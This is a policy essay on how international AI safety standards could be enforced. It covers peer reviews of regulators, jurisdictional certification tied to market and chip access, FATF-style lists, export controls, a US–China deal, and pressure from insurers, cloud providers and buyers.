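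The worry that inspections would expose secrets has blocked agreements before. During talks on a nuclear test ban in the early 1960s, the Soviet Union would accept no more than three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted at least seven. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests and banned those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which countries could monitor from outside the testing country's borders. A review of AI oversight can make a similar compromise by leaving out weights, training methods and the content of dangerous tests. Reviewers could read redacted files in the host country and take no copies. Evaluators should also keep details such as biological test questions out of the published report, as Canada's AI institute has argued in *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED Canada).

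The agency decides what to black out, so it could hide its own failures along with the company's secrets. A reviewer from a neutral country could read a few unredacted files and check whether the redactions were justified. Question 11 would still be the hardest to answer, because describing how an agency protects a model could help someone steal it.

Military and state-run projects are harder to inspect, because governments will almost certainly refuse to open them. Aviation has the same gap, since the Chicago Convention does not cover military aircraft. But fighter jets and airliners are different machines, whereas an army may use the same AI model as the public. Some of the worst dangers are also military. Experts in a US–China dialogue warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked,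 according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

Governments could limit the gap by defining the exemption narrowly. A model trained by a company would stay within the review even if the army bought it, and only the army's use would be exempt. For a model that a government trains itself, reviewers could ask who supervises the project and record "not assessed" instead of a pass. This works only while private companies build the most capable models, as they do now in both countries. If a government moved that work into a defence laboratory, reviewers would be grading the less important part of its AI programme.

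Experts are also scarce, but reviewing governments would take a manageable number of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that its plans for auditing companies would require the number of auditors to grow rapidly, and a review of governments would compete for some of the same people. A Basel-style team has about seven members and takes roughly a year, so reviewing ten jurisdictions every two years would require five teams at a time, or about 35 people. For comparison, Seah and colleagues credit about 70 contributors to the joint test of AI agents alone. Lawyers and auditors could fill many of the places, and one or two technical experts per team could judge whether an agency's testers were competent.

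A two-year cycle would still be slow for AI, since developers would release several models between reviews and an agency could lose its best staff. Agencies could update their answers on staffing and incident deadlines every six months, and the full reviews could check whether those updates were true.

Finally, the grades might have no consequences. Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues found that oversight provisions made no measurable difference to treaties outside trade and finance. The EU was also slow to act on its poor Basel grade.

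Reviews can prompt improvements before anyone publishes a grade. An AI agency could act on draft findings, as Basel Committee members have done. It could, for example, use a finding about unfilled posts to ask for more funding. Reviews would probably have the most effect where a government wanted to supervise developers well but lacked the staff. A government that had decided not to supervise its companies could accept a bad grade, unless a foreign regulator, large customer or supplier that those companies depended on was prepared to act on it.

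## Whether access to markets and chips could enforce AI standards

Peer reviews would probably have little effect on a government that did not mind a bad result. Trager and colleagues propose a system in which a country that failed its review would lose foreign customers for its AI products, and might also lose its supply of AI chips. They call this jurisdictional certification, which means certifying that a state's regulation meets a standard instead of certifying each firm or product.

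### How certification would enforce itself

The scheme, which excludes military and intelligence systems, has four parts:

1. A group of states founds an International AI Organization (IAIO), which agrees minimum standards. It certifies a state that has written them into law and can enforce them.
2. Members admit an AI product only if every jurisdiction in its supply chain has a certificate.
3. Members may refuse to export AI chips and other inputs to uncertified states.
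4. After a transition period, a state keeps its certificate only if its own law contains these restrictions.

Trager and colleagues sketch standards that would require licences for frontier models, for the companies that train them and for large data centres. Their example thresholds are 10²⁴ training operations for a model, a tenth of the EU's figure, and 1,000 AI chips for a data centre. Data centres could not serve unlicensed developers. National regulators would inspect the companies, so foreign officials would not see the leading laboratories' secrets. A country without its own experts could ask the IAIO to inspect them.

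The requirement that members enforce the bans addresses a problem that weakens most international penalties. Suppose ten states have joined, and barring an outsider's AI products costs each of them 2 in higher prices and lost trade. Each ban pushes the outsider towards better rules, which is worth 0.5 to every member. One ban therefore produces total benefits of 5 at a cost of 2, but the state that imposes it receives only 0.5. Without the requirement, every member would prefer to leave the bans to the others, and no state would impose one.

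Now suppose a member that drops its ban loses its certificate, and the other nine then shut out its products, which costs it 10. It is better off paying 2 to enforce the ban. Members who wanted to stop enforcing would have to persuade the others to change the rules together, which is why Trager and colleagues say the requirement reverses the usual free-rider problem.

They also point out that if a state with a large market left, others might follow. In the example, suppose that state accounted for 6 of the 10 that each member would lose by exclusion. Each remaining member would then lose only 4 by being excluded. The remaining members would also have to ban the departed state's products, which might raise the cost of enforcement from 2 to 7, so each would do better by leaving.

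The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, contained a similar rule. Members had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members, and every UN member state eventually joined. The economist Scott Barrett gives the trade restrictions much of the credit. But the restrictions were easier to enforce because only a few companies made the chemicals and customs laboratories could test refrigerant for them.

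### Lists modelled on the Financial Action Task Force

Other proposals rely on published lists, as the FATF does against money laundering, rather than on import bans written into every member's law. *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, from the American think tank SCSP, describes a forum under the G20 in which regulators would review one another. Countries that failed a review could expect companies to withdraw and investors to hesitate. SCSP would invite China, partly to keep it from forming a rival group with different rules.

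Large AI companies would vote in SCSP's forum, but states together would have twice as many votes. A state's number of votes would depend on how many large AI companies it hosts, with a minimum of one. If the United States hosted eight such companies, China six and 18 other members none, the states would have 32 votes and the companies 16. The US and Chinese governments and their companies would hold 30 of the 48 votes, so the countries that most needed reviewing would control the standards.

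In *The Pope and Anthropic agree*, Wagman (2026) draws on her time as a senior FATF official and proposes starting with risks that governments already agree about. Panels of public and private experts would judge countries and companies on outcomes, because technical requirements would be obsolete within months. Those that complied would gain trust and market access, and non-compliance would become steadily more expensive.

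Shankar suggests in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* that listed countries might lose access to advanced AI systems or the cloud services that run them. He notes that G7 governments would first have to align their AI and data protection policies much more closely.

A list of countries with inadequate AI rules, modeled on the FATF's, would have trouble reaching the right countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that ten of the 20 had no binding rule for general-purpose AI, and that the EU and Brazil had more than half of the 85 binding provisions in the sample. Such a list would therefore be long from the start, and most of the countries on it would have no frontier developer to regulate. The FATF has good reason to list small countries because criminals move money through them, but the most dangerous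 AI models come mainly from the United States and China.

The FATF has not been strict with powerful members. In 2016 its assessors rated the United States non-compliant on the rule that governments should be able to find out who really owns a company, but the United States did not go on either list.

### What a border can stop

Customs officers cannot stop a model that people use over the internet, but a government can order the developer to stop serving its residents. Such an order works fairly well if the company wants those residents' business. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company closed ChatGPT to Italian users. OpenAI added privacy notices and an age check, and the service returned four weeks later.

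Users were harder to stop. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian software developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days of the ChatGPT block and then recovered, while use of tools for getting around such blocks rose. The block still put pressure on OpenAI, because it lost the ordinary customers who did not bother to get around it.

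Denying market access does not work against an open-weight model, because the developer publishes the weights and anyone can copy and run them. In January 2025 Italy blocked the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, over data protection. DeepSeek's R1 model was still free to download, and Microsoft was already offering it to customers from its own data centres.

Stopping people from running such a model is also difficult. R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. They fit on a single server with eight chips that have 141 gigabytes of memory each. The certification proposal would license data centres with more than about 1,000 chips, so a company or a criminal group could run the model without coming near the threshold.

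Members could still forbid the sale of products built on uncertified open-weight models. Established companies would mostly obey, because customers and regulators can ask which model they use, but people planning a cyberattack would not. To prevent misuse of an open-weight model, a regulator has to act before the developer publishes the weights, and only the developer's own government can do that reliably. If that government stays outside the scheme, members can punish it afterwards but can't get the weights back.

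Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than goods, and expect that governments will need new forms of export control. Their scheme is strongest against companies that sell AI products in member states under their own name.

### The pull of the European market

The EU already applies its rules to any company that places a general-purpose model on its market, wherever the company is based. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue was about 164.5 billion dollars in 2024, so its maximum fine would have been about 4.9 billion dollars.

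Most leading American developers, including Amazon and Microsoft, signed the EU's code of practice, but Meta refused. No Chinese developer was on the European Commission's list of signatories in August 2025.

Some companies have withheld products from Europe, though mostly before those rules applied and because of other laws. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next models there that handle images, blaming unpredictable regulation. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, excluded companies based in the EU. Apple delayed its AI features in Europe because of competition law, then introduced them in spring 2025.

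In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, also lobbied for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission refused to delay the rules on general-purpose models, but later proposed postponing those on high-risk systems. In August 2025 Trump added to the pressure by threatening tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory.

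Access to the European market seems to be enough to make American developers document their safety procedures and report incidents. These requirements may spread beyond Europe, because a developer has little reason to keep a second set of procedures for the rest of the world. Rules about what a model may say or do spread less easily, because a developer can change the model's settings for each country. Companies also seem to have withheld few, if any, frontier models worldwide because of European safety rules.

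Chinese developers would lose less if they were shut out of the European market, because few of them earn much from AI there. A company that releases its model weights for free can also reach European users without an office or a bank account in Europe. The EU can fine a Chinese company that sells phones or cloud services in Europe, but it has little leverage over a laboratory like DeepSeek.

### Whether chips could be a reward

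Chips are much easier to control than models because only a few companies can make them. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) reports that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain in 2024. The Taiwanese company TSMC made 90% of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, made the most advanced machines for printing them.

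O'Keefe proposes that these countries offer access to chips and AI systems to states that adopt safety rules. Members of the agreement would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits, especially with poorer countries, and prevent outsiders from undercutting them. A state that broke the rules could lose its access. He warns that a government might accept the chips, then leave the agreement and keep them. Renting out computing time would reduce that risk, since a supplier can switch off a service more easily than it can recover a chip.

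Current American policy does not offer this exchange. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rule that the Commerce Department announced on 16 November. The rule tightens restrictions on overseas data centres that might serve companies from countries under American arms embargoes, including China, and requires data centres to check who owns their customers. It also requires new licences for sales of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will pass the chips on.

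Chinese companies that could not buy powerful chips had been able to rent them abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. A new US rule treats remote access to these chips as an export, so renting large blocks of them now requires a licence. Providers have until 17 February 2027 to get one or cut off access. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports a chip research firm's estimate that the rule has delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business.

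None of the reported conditions concerns how a country regulates AI. Brazil has some of the most extensive binding rules among the middle powers, yet its companies now need licences. The Indonesian or Thai government would have no reason to expect a law on testing frontier models to bring it more chips.

Access to chips is less likely to enforce AI standards in China. The rule's stated purpose is to keep companies from countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, from the conservative advocacy group American Compass, calls for a ban on all sales of advanced AI chips to China. Trump had already agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China one of its stronger chips in return for a quarter of the revenue. Washington has withheld chips to protect its lead and allowed sales for a share of the revenue,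 but it has not offered access in return for safety rules.

The chips China already has also weaken the threat to withhold them. The same research firm estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million chips. If each ran at half its nominal 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in less than six hours. Nobody could link them all that efficiently, but a small fraction would be enough to train a frontier model. China is also building its own chip industry, so each year it would lose less from an American refusal to sell it chips.

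Access to chips has been more effective as leverage with countries that want to work with the United States. In 2024 the Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment as part of a partnership with Microsoft that gave it access to American technology. The Carnegie Endowment recommended in 2025 that the United States use chips to strike deals with states that lean towards neither the United States nor China. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia include security safeguards and preserve the American lead. These conditions concern theft and rivalry. An export licence could also require a national system for reporting AI incidents, but the US government would first have to want other countries to regulate AI.

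### The supply-chain pact of November 2026

America's partners are already cooperating on chips, though not to enforce AI standards. The Trump administration started Pax Silica to secure supplies for AI, and by mid-2026 it had grown to 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. In November some of its members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity.

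Press reports give different numbers of signatories. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), relaying the Financial Times, listed nine: the United States, Japan, Australia, Israel, Britain, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported ten. An American official expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

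The signatories of Pax Silica agreed to identify sensitive technologies and infrastructure and to protect them from illicit transfer that could help another country's armed forces or spies. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reported five working groups and no immediate trade restrictions. The reported terms do not include testing or containing models. Bean notes criticism that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it excludes Canada and Mexico, but he still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind.

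The pact could supply part of what certification needs, because its members would learn to coordinate controls on the same goods. But they have not agreed on what another country would have to do to satisfy them.

### Adding strategic value to the adoption rule

A state facing market access conditions adopts a standard when sL, its expected loss from exclusion, exceeds C, its cost of complying. For frontier AI the rule needs two more terms:

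s × L + K > C + V

K is what the state would lose if certified countries stopped supplying it with chips and computing. V is the strategic value it places on developing AI without the standard, including any military advantage and the fear of falling behind a rival. The figures in the table are invented.

| State | s × L | K | C | V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small importer | 4 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 14 > 7: adopts |
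| Middle power | 30 | 25 | 15 | 20 | 55 > 35: adopts |
| Leading AI power | 50 | 20 | 20 | 200 | 70 < 220: stays out |

The small importer sells little AI abroad, so the threat of losing markets would not persuade it, but the threat of losing chips would. If the IAIO inspected its companies and cut C from 6 to 2, the country would adopt the standard even without that threat, since 4 is more than 3. Help with inspections can therefore replace coercion in a country that has no strong reason to refuse.

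Access to chips decides whether the middle power joins. If chips were left out, it would compare 30 with 35 and stay out. Certification would reach such countries best if chip-making states belonged to the scheme and shared its aims.

The leading power stays out even if every foreign market excludes it, because s × L then rises to 100 and the total of 120 is still far below 220. A state might be this determined if it believed that the first country to build much more capable AI would gain a lasting advantage.

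V is not fixed, however, because much of it depends on the rival. Suppose it falls from 200 to 30 if the rival observes the same standard, and let p be the probability that the rival does so. The leading power then adopts when

70 > 20 + 30p + 200(1 − p)

This requires p to be above about 88%. A bigger import ban would lower that threshold slowly. Reliable inspection of the rival would help more, since it raises p directly.

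### A club of allies or a narrow deal

Trager, Kreps and Harack write in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the proposal, that a few states could start the certification scheme with only a very partial consensus. The FATF grew from a small group in this way, and China joined 18 years after the G7 countries founded it.

Developers have made the G7 a similar proposal. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked for an American-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies, as quoted in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable*. Three days after Hassabis published a more detailed plan in July 2026, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, according to *The U.S. is about to design an AI regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. The administration did not adopt the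 federal version.

A club of allies would be hard to start because the governments with the strongest rules do not control the chips, while the United States has most of the leverage over chips but only voluntary testing of frontier models. The United States would fail the club's review if the standard required compulsory testing, and weakening the standard so that it passed would mean certifying what American companies already do. A club without the United States could keep uncertified products out of Europe and perhaps Japan, but could not threaten anyone's supply of Nvidia chips.

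Beijing would also see a club led by Washington as another part of the competition over chips. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily has already objected to the San Francisco Declaration in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026). China proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and could use it to offer other countries different rules and certificates.

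The alternative is an agreement between the United States and China that covers a few risks and includes no import bans. Both countries would have to benefit from the agreement itself. Suppose a rule that keeps hacking tests off the internet costs each country 5 and has a V of only 2 because it barely slows development. Each country that adopts it prevents damage worth 4 at home and 4 abroad. A country adopting it alone would bear a total cost of 7 (5 + 2) to avoid damage worth 4, so it would decline. If both adopted it, each would avoid damage worth 8 for the same cost.

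Each country would still gain by cheating. A country that dropped the rule while its rival kept it would save 4 and give up nothing, compared with a net gain of 1 from complying. The deal therefore needs inspections that let each government see whether the other's agency has checked its test sites. Cheating is less tempting here than it would be under limits on the most capable models, because the stakes are smaller.

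Trump and Xi have taken a small step in this direction. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on 19 November 2026 to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but does not define the phrase. The American chip rule took effect the same day, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Analysts told CNA in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that the new curbs could test the fragile détente between the two countries.

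A narrow US–China deal looks more achievable, especially for containment and incident reporting. But it would not bind developers in other countries, which is why Wagman considers such a deal insufficient, though essential. A club is better suited to bringing in small and middle powers. It would have far more force if Washington and Beijing had already accepted the standard at home, because every founding member would then be following the rules it demanded of others.

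### Insurers, cloud providers and large buyers

Private companies can also demand safety measures, as banks do when they avoid customers in grey-listed countries.

Insurers could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them, though the market for AI insurance is young. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses caused by faulty AI tools through Armilla, a start-up that assesses the tools first. The same year, AIG and two other large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. Excluding a risk does little to reduce it, although a company that bears its own losses may become more careful.

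Correlated failures are the main difficulty for insurers. Suppose 10,000 companies each pay 15,000 dollars a year for 1 million dollars of cover. If 1% of them suffer unrelated AI failures, the insurer pays out 100 million of the 150 million it collected in premiums. If all 10,000 use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer owes 10 billion. Insurers can therefore price the mistakes of an office chatbot much more easily than a catastrophe, which is the risk that frontier standards mainly address.

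Cloud providers are better placed to act because developers need their data centres to train and run large models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that providers could secure models, keep records of large training runs, verify customers' claims and sometimes enforce rules. Providers can restrict service even to governments. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit after press reports that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

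But Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. These providers would be judging companies whose success they profit from, so competitors would have reason to distrust their judgments. Providers seem most likely to check customers carefully where a government can punish them for failing to, as the November chip rule now allows.

Large buyers can get a developer to change its product when their own interests are at stake. In 2023 JPMorgan and Samsung restricted their staff's use of ChatGPT, partly to protect confidential data. That August OpenAI launched a version for businesses and promised not to train its models on their data, a promise it probably made partly because of such restrictions. Buyers have less reason to ask whether a model could help a stranger attack a hospital, because they would not bear most of the damage.

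fathomai, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, argues that private governance reaches its limits quickly without state backing. Payment cards are a partial exception. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies wrote a common data security standard in the 2000s and made it a term of their contracts, so a shop that ignores it risks fines or losing the ability to take cards. The card companies had a direct interest because they and their banks paid for much of the fraud. A few cloud providers could write a similar term into their contracts with AI developers, but none appears to have made an independent safety audit a condition of renting its chips.
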